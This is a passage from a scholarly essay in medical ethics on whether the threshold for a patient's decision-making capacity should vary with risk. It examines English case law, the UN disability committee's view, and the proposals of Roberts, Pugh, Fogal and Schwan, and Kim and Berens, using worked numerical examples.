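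The second route is to vary the effort that goes into an assessment. When the risk is high, doctors should spend more time, gather more evidence and consult more people, while keeping the same standard. Shipsides and colleagues find support for this in the European Court of Human Rights. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), a man with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and his doctors took the refusals at face value. The court held that they had breached his right to life by not examining his capacity. In *Traskunova v Russia* (2022), it criticised doctors who had accepted a mentally ill woman's consent to a second clinical trial without properly assessing her, although her condition had worsened during the first.

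An assessor's values can affect whom he investigates, just as they can when a refusal triggers an assessment, but a capable person keeps the right to decide if the investigation is accurate. *Traskunova* also shows that the duty can apply to patients who agree. A hospital that checked consent to dangerous treatments as carefully as refusals of safe ones would avoid some of the bias that comes from assessing only people who refuse.

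The third route applies outside court, where people make most decisions about capacity. Section 5 protects carers and doctors from liability if they take reasonable steps to establish whether someone has capacity, and reasonably believe that he lacks it and that what they do is in his best interests. Shipsides and colleagues argue that in an emergency, slight grounds may be enough for a reasonable belief in incapacity if the treatment would protect the person's vital interests. Doctors need stronger grounds for accepting that he has capacity if respecting his decision would put him in serious danger.

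This looks much like the evidence version, applied where no judge is present, and of the three it does the least to keep out the assessor's values. Suppose an ambulance crew has a few minutes to decide whether to treat a confused man who is bleeding heavily and refuses help. If they treat him in the honest and reasonable belief that he lacks capacity, they are probably safe from liability even if he later turns out to have had it. Hardly anyone would object if the wound would obviously kill him. But the same protection covers slower and more disputable decisions, such as whether a man like Mr Collier can go back to his squalid house, and there the carers' ranking of harms affects how readily they find him incapable. Shipsides and colleagues' claim that the Act avoids both objections to the sliding scale therefore holds better for the Act's definition of capacity than for section 5.

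Sometimes a court overrides a person's choice while accepting that the person has capacity. Talukdar describes the case of BF, a blind and infirm 97-year-old who had been living in squalor under his son's undue influence and wanted to go home from a care placement. He passed the Act's test, but the judge protected him anyway under the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, a power separate from the Act. One can defend this as protecting BF's freedom from his son, or attack it as hard paternalism. Because the judge did not have to pretend that BF was unable to decide, critics can argue about the real reason for the interference.

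### Should the law test capacity at all?

The United Nations committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities thinks tests of mental capacity should not determine anyone's legal rights. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee distinguished mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights. It held that a real or perceived lack of mental capacity never justifies denying legal capacity. In its view, functional tests discriminate against disabled people and rest on the false assumption that assessors can accurately judge the inner workings of a person's mind. The committee said states should support people in making decisions. If nobody can establish what a person wants even after significant efforts, it said, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead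 of her best interests.

This would remove the step at which people lose the authority to decide for themselves because others disagree with them. Shipsides and colleagues leave the challenge aside because capacity laws will probably remain in force in many countries. The main substantive reply is that some people cannot make a particular decision even with excellent support, so in practice someone else will decide for them. Without a test of capacity, doctors would have to accept a refusal like the one in *Arskaya* or override it on another basis, which might give the patient fewer safeguards.

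The committee's alternative also requires judgment. A man who refuses surgery because of a delusion that his doctors want to kill him has a clear preference against it, and probably a strong wish to live. Whoever interprets his will and preferences must decide which of the two to follow. This is better than asking what would be best for him, because the interpreter is looking for the man's own values. But an interpreter who thinks the surgery is obviously sensible may find the wish to live more authentic than the refusal.

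British law has recently given more effect to the wishes of people who lack capacity, but only when they agree to their care arrangements. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) describes a decision in which seven UK Supreme Court judges set aside the court's 2014 *Cheshire West* ruling on when care arrangements deprive someone of liberty. The judges held that a person who lacks the capacity to decide about her residence and care can still give a form of consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive her of her liberty. Her consent takes the arrangements outside Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to liberty.

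The decision does not change the test for capacity, and it spares contented people a legal process they may not want. But if two women who lack capacity live under the same restrictions, which would otherwise amount to a deprivation of liberty, now only the one who objects keeps the protection of Article 5, and the one who consents loses it. Someone must also judge whether a quiet resident is consenting or has just stopped objecting.

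## Can risk be measured by the person's own values?

A defender of the sliding scale can accept that every estimate of risk contains values and reply that those values should be the patient's. The assessor would still ask how much worse her choice is than the best alternative, but would rate the outcomes by what matters to her. The woman who thinks life with one leg is worth less than half as much as life with two would then need no extra decision-making ability to refuse an amputation.

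Buchanan and Brock go part of the way towards measuring risk by the person's own values, and Roberts cites them for the idea. According to Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient*, course notes on their work, they think a competent person needs a stable and consistent conception of the good. But they presume that a refusal is against the patient's interests, so the doctor's rating of the risk stands unless the patient's values are strong enough to displace it. This is awkward for patients of middling ability, the only ones a sliding scale affects, because they may be bad at explaining what they value.

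Few authors have defended the reply in full. Berens and Kim classified six publications as relying mainly on the person's own idea of well-being, and only two of these, Buchanan and Brock's 1986 article and Roberts's, support the ability version. Another nine publications mix the person's own idea with an objective or shared one, and six of those support the ability version.

### Roberts's magician

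Roberts starts from the view that a capacity test is meant to protect people's ability to live by their own values. He thinks living this way requires the ability to acquire knowledge, to choose means to one's ends, and to form and revise a life plan. A life plan, in his sense, ranks a person's values and settles how much risk to one goal she will accept for the sake of another. It may be partly unspoken and may contain gaps or contradictions that she notices only when she faces a difficult choice.

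The risk of an option then depends on how likely a bad outcome is and how far it would set back the person's life plan. The riskier the option, the more fully she must show the three abilities. Roberts rejects an objective measure, such as medical best interests, because it could raise the threshold for something she does not consider a risk.

He illustrates this with two people who want surgeons to remove a healthy limb. One is a magician who works as a barista but dreams of performing card tricks full time. He hates accepting help, and he wants his hand amputated. The other, Sandra, has wanted to lose a leg for years and has tried living with crutches and a wheelchair. She accepts that some activities she values would become harder. The clinical team decides that amputation is very risky for the magician but not for Sandra, so it sets a high threshold for him and a low one for her. He fails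 his, although he could have met the one she passes.

Roberts acknowledges that this seems to hold the magician to his own values. He replies that stopping the operation is closer to requiring the magician to live by those values than to preventing him from doing so. He argues that autonomy is more than an absence of obstacles, so a person may sometimes exercise it better with fewer options.

This improves on a scale that uses the doctor's values, since a doctor can't raise Sandra's threshold just because he finds her wish bizarre. But the magician still needs more ability to act against his plan than to follow it. If he has stopped caring about magic, his request for surgery may be the first sign of it, and the team will measure that request against the plan he is abandoning. If he had given up card tricks five years earlier, the same request would have looked much safer. Roberts counts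 revising a life plan among the abilities that make someone competent, yet his threshold makes a newly revised plan harder to act on than a long-standing one.

### A Jehovah's Witness refuses blood

The reply works best for a patient with firm and well-known values. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness is bleeding internally. He has a 95% chance of survival with a transfusion and a 60% chance without one. His doctor rates survival at 1 and death at 0, so accepting blood scores 0.95 and refusing it scores 0.60. The risk of refusing is the difference, 0.35. Under the earlier rule, where the required ability is 0.4 plus half the risk, the patient needs an ability of 0.575 to refuse and 0.4 to accept.

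The patient believes that accepting blood would be a grave sin. He would rather live than die, but he rates life after a transfusion at only 0.3. Accepting now scores 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.285, while refusing still scores 0.60. Refusal is now the safer choice and requires an ability of only 0.4. If his ability is 0.5, he may refuse blood when risk is measured by his own values, but not when it is measured by the doctor's.

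If he says yes, the risk of accepting blood, measured by his own values, is 0.315, so he needs an ability of about 0.56, which he does not have. Someone else must then decide for him, and a conscientious relative who knows his religion might refuse the transfusion. The uncomfortable result is that he could die after asking for blood that would probably have saved him.

A supporter of the reply might say the patient's request shows that he values survival more than anyone thought, which is quite possible. But if an assessor may infer a patient's values from the choice itself, every choice will look best by those values, its risk will always be zero, and the threshold will never rise. For the threshold to vary with risk, the assessor has to find evidence of the patient's values outside the present decision, such as in what he said last year or how he has lived. The patient then needs more decision-making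 ability to depart from those values than to follow them.

### Graber's appeal to evidence

In *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021), Graber avoids this difficulty by letting risk affect the evidence for capacity but not the ability required. The argument relies on the standard of a reasonable person and the standing assumption that patients have capacity, both of which Graber considers fairly uncontroversial in medical ethics. Neither requires weighing a patient's welfare against her autonomy.

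One way to connect the two ideas is to treat a surprising choice as evidence against the assumption. Suppose 1,000 patients are offered a safe and effective treatment. Of the 900 who have capacity, 45 refuse it, and of the 100 who lack capacity, 50 refuse it. Fewer than half of the 95 people who refuse have capacity, compared with about 94% of those who accept. An assessor therefore has good reason to look more closely at refusals, but every patient needs the same level of ability to pass, whether she accepts or refuses.

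Whether a choice is surprising depends on the comparison group. If the 1,000 patients are all Jehovah's Witnesses and the treatment is a blood transfusion, perhaps 810 of the 900 with capacity would refuse. If half of the other 100 also refuse, about 94% of those refusing have capacity, and acceptance becomes the surprising answer. An assessor who asks what a reasonable person would choose, and pictures someone with ordinary secular values, will wrongly treat the Witness's refusal as a warning sign. An assessor using Graber's approach therefore also needs to know the patient's values, but a mistake about them does less harm. The Witness may face an unnecessary assessment, which he can pass, rather than a higher standard of capacity.

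### Which values are the patient's own?

Measuring risk by the patient's values assumes that the assessor can tell what those values are. In some illnesses, the patient's values are the main thing in doubt. Banner and Szmukler name depression, anorexia nervosa and some psychotic illnesses as conditions in which a judgment about capacity may depend on evaluating the patient's beliefs and values.

Consider a young woman with severe anorexia who says that being thin matters more to her than being alive. By those values, refusing food carries no risk, and she needs a decision-making ability of only 0.4 to have the capacity to refuse it. Before she became ill, she wanted to be a vet and have a family. By those earlier values, the risk might be 0.9, and she would need an ability of 0.85. If her ability is 0.7, she has capacity by her current values but not by her earlier ones. Even if her doctor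 never consults his own opinion of thinness, he has to decide which values are really hers, and that decision determines whether he finds that she has capacity.

The same problem arises for Culver and Gert's depressed man, whose refusal of food followed logically from his wish to die. Rating risk by that wish would give him the lowest threshold on the scale. Roberts could answer that severe depression sometimes destroys the ability to form or revise a life plan. If it has done so here, the man lacks an ability that everyone needs, and an assessor can say this without estimating the risk. This is a better answer than raising the threshold, but it doesn't depend on the sliding scale.

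Philosophers often discuss these cases under the heading of authenticity. In *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, Schwan distinguishes two concerns behind appeals to autonomy and defines one of them, authenticity, as a choice's consistency with the person's commitments. That definition suits a patient who does something out of character. It is less useful for the woman with anorexia, because her refusal is consistent with one of her commitments and the doubt is about that commitment. Her doctor could discount any value that the illness produced, but people who have been ill since childhood may have no earlier adult values to return to. Serious illness also changes what people care about in ways nobody would call a symptom.

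Dementia raises the question differently, because the patient's earlier values may be clear and well documented. In his *Introduction* (1986) to a journal issue on decisions for patients in decline, Wikler explains that Ronald Dworkin asks in his contribution, *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, what role such a patient's own preferences should have and whether she remains the same person. Suppose a retired judge always said she would rather die than live without her memory. She now has dementia, enjoys the garden and wants antibiotics for pneumonia. Accepting the antibiotics is the riskier choice by her old values, but refusing them is riskier by her present ones. A rule to use the patient's own values does not specify which set to follow. If her doctor follows the old ones, she needs more decision-making ability to accept a treatment that she wants and that almost anyone would recommend.

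Patients sometimes depart from their usual values for temporary reasons. Appel points out that capacity is often assessed at a single moment, when a patient may make a choice that conflicts with her underlying goals because, for example, she is frustrated with the hospital staff. Goldberg, in *How Bioethics and Case Law Diverge in Assessments of Mental Capacity*, proposes adding a "Narrative Coherence Standard" to the usual four abilities. Checking a decision against the patient's life story could catch such choices, but requiring coherence for capacity would also count against the magician who has lost interest in magic and the Jehovah's Witness who has lost his faith.

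An assessor can often distinguish a lapse from a change of mind by asking again the next day, if the decision can safely wait. The frustrated patient will probably have calmed down, and the former Witness will still want the blood transfusion. A departure from a patient's known values is a good reason to ask her about it, but not to demand more ability from her, because changing her mind doesn't take more ability than keeping it the same.

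### Interpreting values without inventing them

A critic may suspect that assessors who must decide which values are a patient's own will find the ones they like. Banner and Szmukler's use of Davidson offers a partial answer. On their account, an assessor cannot set his own outlook aside, because he needs it to make sense of anyone. But he cannot attribute whatever he likes to a patient, because beliefs come in connected groups. Each belief he attributes to her commits him to attributing many others, and these have to fit what she says and does, as well as the world they share.

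They cite a court case about a woman who refused a medically necessary hysterectomy because she wanted children. She believed she was childless, but she had two grown-up children. The court allowed the hospital to override her. Nobody had to decide whether wanting children was a sensible reason to refuse surgery, or whether the wish was authentic, because her refusal depended on a plainly false belief about her own life that anyone could check.

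An assessor who says that the woman with anorexia "really" wants to live is making a similar kind of claim, and he should be able to support it with evidence, such as that she keeps her appointments, makes plans for next summer, or is frightened when her heart races. If she does none of these things and has said the same thing for fifteen years, his claim looks more like a hope. Banner and Szmukler are right that making a claim which needs this kind of support is different from freely projecting one's own values onto her.

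The constraint is weaker for values than for beliefs. A birth certificate could show that the hysterectomy patient's belief was incorrect, but no comparable evidence can show that someone is wrong about how much being thin matters. The assessor can mainly check whether her values fit together, and more than one interpretation of her life may pass that check. He may also be tempted to treat a value as correct when he shares it. Banner and Szmukler reply that it is better to acknowledge such influences openly than to pretend that an assessment is neutral. That makes the assessor's interpretation easier to challenge, but someone still has to choose an interpretation when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

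### Refusing without comparing the options

A further proposal gives the patient's values a more direct role. Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021), in *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, argue that some patients have the capacity to refuse treatment even though they fail the standard test, which requires them to understand and compare all the options. They think a patient can still make an informed refusal if she has an overriding objection to some burden of every treatment on offer (burdens-based capacity) or an overriding goal that treatment would frustrate (goals-based capacity).

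Their main example is Mrs P, a 77-year-old with dementia, kidney disease and several other conditions. She came to hospital from a nursing home after refusing food and medication for five days and saying that she "just wants to die". With regular dialysis and feeding, she would probably live to leave hospital. She says she wants no more procedures or tubes and wants to go home, but she can't explain what the catheter in her chest is for. Her doctors set a high threshold for capacity because refusing treatment would probably kill her, and they find that she doesn't meet it. Her daughter consents to dialysis and a feeding tube. Staff can provide these only by sedating and restraining Mrs P, and she dislodges the tube.

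Navin and colleagues compare Mrs P with someone who hates moving house so much that he won't look at other homes. He knows that any of them would involve moving, even though he knows nothing about their kitchens or prices. A committed celibate can likewise turn down all potential partners without learning about each one. If no benefit would make more tubes acceptable to Mrs P, she does not need to know how the kinds of feeding tube differ.

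They do not think her words alone are enough. Her doctors should confirm that she gives the same reason consistently, that nobody is coercing her, that her refusal does not result from delusion or mental illness, and that she understands in general terms how serious the consequences could be. They also want evidence that her goal or objection is overriding, which could come from what she says now, what she has said in the past, or how she has lived. A record of her saying that she never wanted to die attached to machines would support her refusal, even if she could no longer explain it.

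Unlike the sliding scale, this test does not set a higher standard for refusals that are likely to be fatal. It also answers the objection about agreement better than Roberts does, because nobody has to calculate how bad the refusal would be for Mrs P, by her values or anyone else's. But the test applies only to refusals, and Navin and colleagues leave open whether it could extend to consent. Unless it does, a patient may have capacity to refuse a treatment but not to accept it, the reverse of the old asymmetry.

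The test also requires more comparison than the house-moving example suggests. Mrs P mentions two goals, dying and going home. Treatment would frustrate the first but might be the only way to achieve the second, at least if "home" means the nursing home. To find out which goal her refusal serves, someone has to ask her what she would want if a few weeks of dialysis could get her home, and she has to be able to follow the question. Navin and colleagues similarly say that children who refuse every vaccine because they hate needles probably lack burdens-based capacity, since they are unlikely to understand the harm that could result from refusing. Mrs P must also understand the harm that could result from her refusal, if only roughly, before her objection can count as overriding.

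The condition about mental illness raises the problem of authenticity again. A woman with anorexia could have an overriding goal, have pursued it all her life and understand fairly well that it may kill her. She would pass or fail depending on whether her assessor attributed the goal to her or to her illness.

Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, sympathise with Navin and colleagues' concerns but think their proposal changes too little. They argue that all three kinds of capacity belong to the standard framework and differ only in the type and degree of the usual abilities they require. They also describe all three as relative to risk, which is hard to reconcile with Navin and colleagues' statement that their argument does not depend on how consequential the treatment is.

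Fogal and Schwan's larger complaint is that assessments of capacity obscure the ethical reasons for letting a patient decide or stopping her. They think that adjusting the test will not help. Mrs P's case gives them some support. Her doctors justified restraining her by saying that she could not explain her catheter. If they had said instead that they thought her life was worth prolonging against her will, her daughter or an ethics committee could have argued with them about that.

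## Should risk be taken out of the capacity test?

Mrs P's doctors could have judged her abilities without considering the danger of her refusal, and still have acted on that danger. Critics of the sliding scale have suggested two ways to do this. Risk could determine how sure an assessor must be that a patient has capacity. Or doctors could ignore risk until they had decided whether she had capacity, and then decide openly whether to override her refusal. Defenders of the scale answer that risk belongs in the test itself.

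### More proof instead of more ability

Wicclair, DeMarco and Parker all favour the evidence version of the sliding scale, on which a more dangerous choice requires stronger proof of capacity but not greater ability. In Berens and Kim's review, all 12 publications that support only the evidence version date from 1990 or later, whereas six of the eight from before 1990 support the ability version. Berens and Kim explain that critics often adopt the evidence version because it lets risk matter, as most people think it should, without the supposed flaws of the ability version.

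Pugh uses Douglas's distinction between true capacity and the test for it. A person has true capacity if she has the abilities she needs to decide autonomously. The test sets the level of ability she must show before others will treat her decision as autonomous. A nervous patient may fail the test despite having true capacity, and a fluent one may pass without having it. On the evidence version, risk affects only the test.

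How sure an assessor should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has capacity, *H* the loss from honouring the choice of a patient who lacks it, and *O* the loss from overruling a patient who has it. Honouring her choice has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*, and overruling it has an expected loss of *p* × *O*. The assessor should therefore find that she has capacity if

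*p* > *H* / (*H* + *O*)

If *O* and *H* are both 1, he needs to be more than 50% sure. If *H* rises to 9 while *O* stays at 1, he needs to be more than 90% sure. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone made a similar trade-off when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this formula, his ten-to-one ratio requires a probability of guilt of about 91%.

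With *H* at 9, the rule requires assessors to overrule a patient even when they are 85% sure that she is capable, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of capacity. English courts could not follow the rule anyway, because they apply the same standard of proof whatever the consequences.

The assessor also has to supply *H* and *O*. Two doctors might agree that the woman with the infected leg is 70% likely to have capacity, and both put *O* at 0.1, on the scale where the difference between death and life with both legs is 1. The doctor who values life with one leg at 0.9 thinks refusal would cost her 0.455, so he requires a probability of 82% and overrules her. His colleague, who values it at 0.6, puts the cost at 0.17, requires 63% and lets her refuse. Although they agree about her capacity, whether she may refuse depends on how much the doctor assessing her values life with one leg.

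*O* is just as contestable. If the first doctor thought that amputating a capable woman's leg against her will was as bad as letting her die, he would set *O* at 1, and a probability of 31% would be enough. Someone who thinks that nothing could justify overriding a capable patient might want to make *O* infinite, but the required probability would then fall to zero, and doctors could not overrule anyone who had the slightest chance of being capable. Anyone willing to overrule patients who might be capable is therefore giving *O* a finite value.

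The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The same reasoning applies to the judgment that a patient has capacity, since evidence never completely proves that either.

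The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A psychiatrist could similarly report that a patient is 70% likely to have capacity and let a judge or committee decide whether that is enough. This would at least make somebody accountable for *H* and *O*. But Rudner had already answered that settling on 70% is itself accepting a hypothesis, and few psychiatrists could defend such an exact figure. A court that always asks what is more likely than not also makes a value judgment, because it in effect treats the two mistakes as equally bad in every case, but it makes that judgment once, before anyone knows about the woman or her leg.

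### Is stronger proof just a harder test?

In 1999, Wilks doubted that the two versions of the sliding scale differ. He argued that a teacher who sets an easier exam lowers the standard students need to meet, even if she says she is only checking it less carefully.

Pugh replies that the teacher must first decide what counts as having learned the material. Students can pass an easy exam without having learned it. He adds an example about quarantine, in which people are infectious only above a viral load of 100 and the only available test detects any load above 50. If the authorities quarantine everyone who tests positive, they will confine some harmless people. If the virus then mutates so that a load of 50 is infectious, the same policy no longer confines harmless people and is much easier to justify. We can't explain why the mutation matters unless being infectious differs from testing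 positive.

Both philosophers are partly right. Suppose that true capacity requires an ability of 0.5 for any decision, and that a patient who wants to refuse treatment scores 0.55 on a test with a typical error of 0.1. If the errors follow a bell curve and the assessor knows nothing else about her, the chance that her ability is at least 0.5 is about 69%. She passes if he needs to be 50% sure but fails if he needs to be 90% sure, which would require a score of about 0.63. For her, requiring more certainty just raises the pass mark, as Wilks says. But if the assessor spends longer with her, reduces the typical error to 0.03 and gets the same score, the chance rises to about 95% and she may refuse. On the ability version in the earlier example, she needed 0.7 to refuse, so more careful testing could only have confirmed that she fell short.

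### Looking harder when more is at stake

Pugh thinks that risk should affect how carefully assessors investigate, but not how much ability a patient must show. He reaches this "quality of evidence" view by criticising Douglas, who argued that wrongly trusting a patient does more harm when she refuses treatment, because doctors usually offer treatments that are good for their patients. Douglas concluded that it might be reasonable to require more ability from a patient who refuses than from one who accepts. Pugh objects that the wrong of overruling a capable patient may also grow with the stakes, for example when doctors wrongly find women incapable of refusing interventions in childbirth. If *H* and *O* both rise from 1 to 9, the required probability stays at 50%.

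Better evidence can also reduce both kinds of mistake, which moving the threshold cannot do. Pugh adapts an example from the official guidance on the Mental Capacity Act. A man who agreed to move into a care home breaks his leg and tells hospital staff that he doesn't want to go back. The nurses think he is depressed and confused. An old-age psychiatrist might find that he isn't depressed, which could stop the staff from wrongly overruling him. His daughter might report that he said the opposite in several long conversations, which could stop them from trusting a passing mood.

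Assessors should not investigate everyone this thoroughly, because the burden of a longer assessment sometimes outweighs the harm it prevents. Suppose an assessor is 60% sure that a patient is capable and would let her decide. A longer assessment would reduce the chance of a mistake from 40% to 10%. If wrongly judging her capable or incapable would do 1 unit of harm, the longer assessment prevents 0.3 units on average. If either mistake would do 9 units, it prevents 2.7. If the staff time, delay and distress of the longer assessment amount to 0.5 units, it is worthwhile only in the second case. Pugh counts such burdens and adds that close scrutiny may damage a patient's trust in her own judgment.

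Using risk to decide how thoroughly to assess a patient is better than using it to raise the required ability or the required probability. If the assessor misjudges what matters to a capable patient, the patient will usually sit through an unnecessary interview but keep her right to decide. Shipsides and colleagues find a similar variation in effort in English law. Pugh accepts, however, that a patient who agrees to a safe operation may need only a basic check while one who refuses it needs a thorough one, so patients who agree with the doctor still face less scrutiny.

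More evidence doesn't always settle the question. After hearing from the psychiatrist and the daughter, the staff may still be only 60% sure about the man with the broken leg, and they have to choose which mistake to risk. Unless a fixed standard of proof determines that choice, *H* and *O* matter again.

### Judging capacity first and overriding openly

Seven publications in Berens and Kim's review, including work by Culver and Gert, by Elliott, and by Buller, take a two-step view. On this view, an assessor judges capacity by the patient's abilities alone, and doctors then ask separately whether they should respect her decision. Elliott complained in 1991 that the sliding scale confuses these two questions. None of the seven publications supports the ability version, while all 12 that settle capacity and authority in a single step do.

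Culver and Gert describe a depressed man who refuses food. Under the two-step view, a hospital could find him competent to refuse and still argue for feeding him, perhaps because his depression will probably lift and he will then be glad to be alive. His family could dispute that forecast or say that he has suffered enough. Under a sliding scale, the hospital would record that he lacked capacity, and his family would have to argue about his mental abilities instead. The English judge who protected the 97-year-old BF while accepting that he had capacity also separated the question of capacity from the question of whether to intervene.

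But the two-step view gives up the protection that a finding of capacity now provides. Ms B won her case because the judge found that she had capacity. On a two-step view, the hospital could have conceded her capacity and still argued for keeping her on the ventilator. Supporters could avoid this by insisting that doctors must always respect a capable refusal. The view would then amount to a fixed standard of capacity, and they would have to answer den Hartogh's question about where to set it.

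Several of the same authors say that the sliding scale makes the rule against overriding capable patients empty. Berens and Kim found this charge in eight publications. Suppose a club promises never to turn away anyone who is properly dressed, but its doorman counts people as properly dressed only if he has already decided to let them in. The club cannot break this promise, but it protects nobody. Wicclair argued in 1991 that "never override a capable patient" becomes a similar tautology if doctors call a patient capable only when they see no sufficient reason to override her. Accepting the rule would then show no real commitment to letting patients decide.

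Brock answered that the charge would succeed only if his account offered no criteria for incapacity except other people's belief that overruling the patient was justified. His account also uses her abilities as a criterion. In the earlier worked model, a patient with an ability of 0.95 may refuse anything, however much her doctors want to treat her, so the rule that capable patients may refuse treatment protects her. But the assessor of the patient at 0.55 has already counted the danger of her refusal in finding that she lacks capacity, so the rule cannot restrain him. Wicclair's charge is therefore right about patients whose verdicts depend on risk, but too strong for the scale as a whole. Brock's answer also assumes that real patients can reach a level of ability at which they may refuse anything, and defenders of the scale seldom specify that level.

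Brock denied that he had confused the two questions. He and Buchanan had considered a two-step model in their book but preferred their own, in which a finding about capacity is itself the decision about who has authority. He is entitled to define capacity that way, but then a finding of incapacity cannot also be the reason for taking a patient's authority away, because it is only a statement that the doctors have decided to do so.

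### Hansel and Gretel

Fogal and Schwan think this circularity is so serious that doctors should stop using capacity to determine whether patients may decide for themselves. They imagine two 40-year-old patients, Hansel and Gretel, who each have moderate paranoia and an infected toe. Both distrust their doctors, doubt that the toe has to come off and dislike the idea of losing it. Their abilities are identical and their decisions are equally complex. But Hansel also has diabetes and respiratory disease, and another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat Gretel if she developed sepsis. Fogal and Schwan think that the doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal.

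The sliding scale gives this result by finding that Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. If capacity is supposed to measure how autonomous a decision is, this finding cannot be right, because Hansel's diabetes doesn't make his refusal less autonomous. High stakes can affect autonomy indirectly, as with a poker player who compulsively folds whenever the bet is large, but that isn't happening to Hansel. Taking risk out of the test doesn't help either, since the doctors would then have to overrule both patients or neither.

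A defender might say that Hansel's refusal is not autonomous enough to deserve respect. Fogal and Schwan reply that Gretel's refusal is just as autonomous, so on that view it would not deserve respect either. Since amputation is also in her interests, her doctors would have no reason to leave her toe alone. Fogal and Schwan conclude that both refusals deserve some respect, but that the danger to Hansel outweighs the respect due to his. Overruling him is paternalism, which they think is sometimes justified, but they object to a practice that hides it behind "a mask of anti-paternalism".

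Fogal and Schwan want to replace the verdict on capacity with a validated measure of the degree to which a patient's decision is autonomous. Doctors would weigh the result against her welfare, her values, the harms of treatment and fairness, and would write down their reasoning. Her decision would always stand if it were above some level of autonomy, which most adults could reach. The change would affect many people, since a review they cite found incapacity in 26% of patients on general medical wards and 44% of nursing home residents.

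Taking risk out of the capacity test might change fewer decisions than it seems to. The earlier model finds capacity if *a* ≥ 0.4 + 0.5*r*, which is the same as *a* − 0.4 ≥ 0.5*r*. In the second form, the left side can be read as the respect that a patient's decision deserves and the right side as the danger of following it. A patient with an ability above 0.9 always decides for herself. A doctor who used these numbers in Fogal and Schwan's way would overrule the same patients as the earlier model. But for the patient at 0.55, her doctors would record that her refusal was fairly autonomous and that they overruled it because they thought it too dangerous. She could then challenge their opinion of the danger, which a bare finding of incapacity would have hidden from her.

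### Kim and Berens's table of errors

Kim and Berens defend the sliding scale against critics who think higher risk should only lead to closer scrutiny of a patient's capacity. The earlier comparison of fixed and variable thresholds counted only capable people whom assessors wrongly overrule. Kim and Berens's table in the *Hastings Center Report* also covers incapable people whom assessors wrongly trust.

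A variable threshold lets more incapable people decide for themselves than a fixed one does when the risk is low, and fewer when it is high. Suppose that 1,000 people in the zone of uncertainty each face a decision, 800 at low risk and 200 at high risk, and that half of each group are capable. Suppose also that assessors using the fixed threshold misjudge 20% of capable people and 20% of incapable people. With the variable threshold, they misjudge 5% of capable people and 40% of incapable people at low risk, and 40% of capable people and 5% of incapable people at high risk.

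| Decisions | Threshold | Capable people overruled | Incapable people trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 low-risk | Fixed | 80 | 80 |
| 800 low-risk | Variable | 20 | 160 |
| 200 high-risk | Fixed | 20 | 20 |
| 200 high-risk | Variable | 40 | 5 |
| All 1,000 | Fixed | 100 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | Variable | 60 | 165 |

These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Kim and Berens describe. The variable threshold leads to more mistakes in total, 225 against 200, so the case for it has to be that those mistakes are less harmful. That is plausible for low-risk decisions, such as choosing between two similar antibiotics.

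For high-risk decisions, the variable threshold stops assessors from accepting the decisions of 15 incapable people, but it also makes them overrule an additional 20 capable people. With these numbers, it is an improvement only if accepting an incapable person's decision is more than a third worse than overruling a capable person's. Doctors who disagree about how bad it is to operate on a capable person against her will can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about which threshold is better.

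Kim and Berens also claim that their account avoids paternalism. The zone of uncertainty gives this claim some support, because a doctor who overrules one of the 40 capable people doesn't know that she is capable. He is mistaken about her abilities, which is different from knowingly overriding a decision that was hers to make. But 20 of the 40 would have kept their right to decide if he had not raised the threshold for their own good. If he raised it because he disliked their choices, they have a complaint that the other 20 do not.

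Their account also brings the two versions of the sliding scale closer together. If a score is only uncertain evidence of competence, requiring a higher score when the risk is high is one way of requiring more certainty, as Wilks's exam suggests. Their account also helps answer Pugh, because an assessor who has finished investigating still needs a threshold.

### Can a harmful choice be a sign of incapacity?

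The proposals so far let harm affect how much ability or proof a patient needs, or whether doctors override her. Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young (2022), in *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence*, give harm a more direct role, arguing that an assessor should sometimes find a person incapable of making a seriously harmful decision because it is harmful. Their main case is C, the woman who refused dialysis after a suicide attempt. Mr Justice MacDonald treated the consequences for her welfare as irrelevant to her capacity, a position they call internalism. They think internalism misrepresents what deciding is, and that in some cases an assessor could not find a person incapable without considering the decision's outcome.

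Pickering and Newton-Howes also co-wrote the 2022 paper that called risk-related standards a nonsense. The two positions are compatible if danger never raises the ability a decision requires, but a harmful choice can show that a person lacks the ability every decision requires. When patients talk convincingly about plans they cannot carry out, an assessor who ignored what happened at home would miss the best evidence.

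The difficulty is knowing which choices are harmful. Schantz and Fox, in *The Nature of Harm*, apply four philosophical theories of harm to C:

- Joel Feinberg held that people are harmed when they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. C's refusal arguably harmed her, since her condition worsened without dialysis.
- Judith Jarvis Thomson's theory also counts being prevented from reaching a better state, so it gives the same answer.
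- For Seana Shiffrin, harm is a conflict between a person's condition and her will. C accepted the consequences of refusing, so they did not harm her.
- James Woodward's theory looks for violated rights or unmet obligations. On this theory, forced dialysis might harm C by violating her right to live by her own values, and letting her die might harm her if her doctors were obliged to give her the best possible care.

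A judge who followed Pickering and colleagues would have to choose among these theories before deciding whether C's choice counted against her. Schantz and Fox add that on Shiffrin's theory, harm is no longer something outside the person's mind, and that on Woodward's theory, harm might count against C whatever she chose. Thomson's theory also has the awkward implication that someone who picks a slightly less effective drug for its milder side effects has harmed herself.

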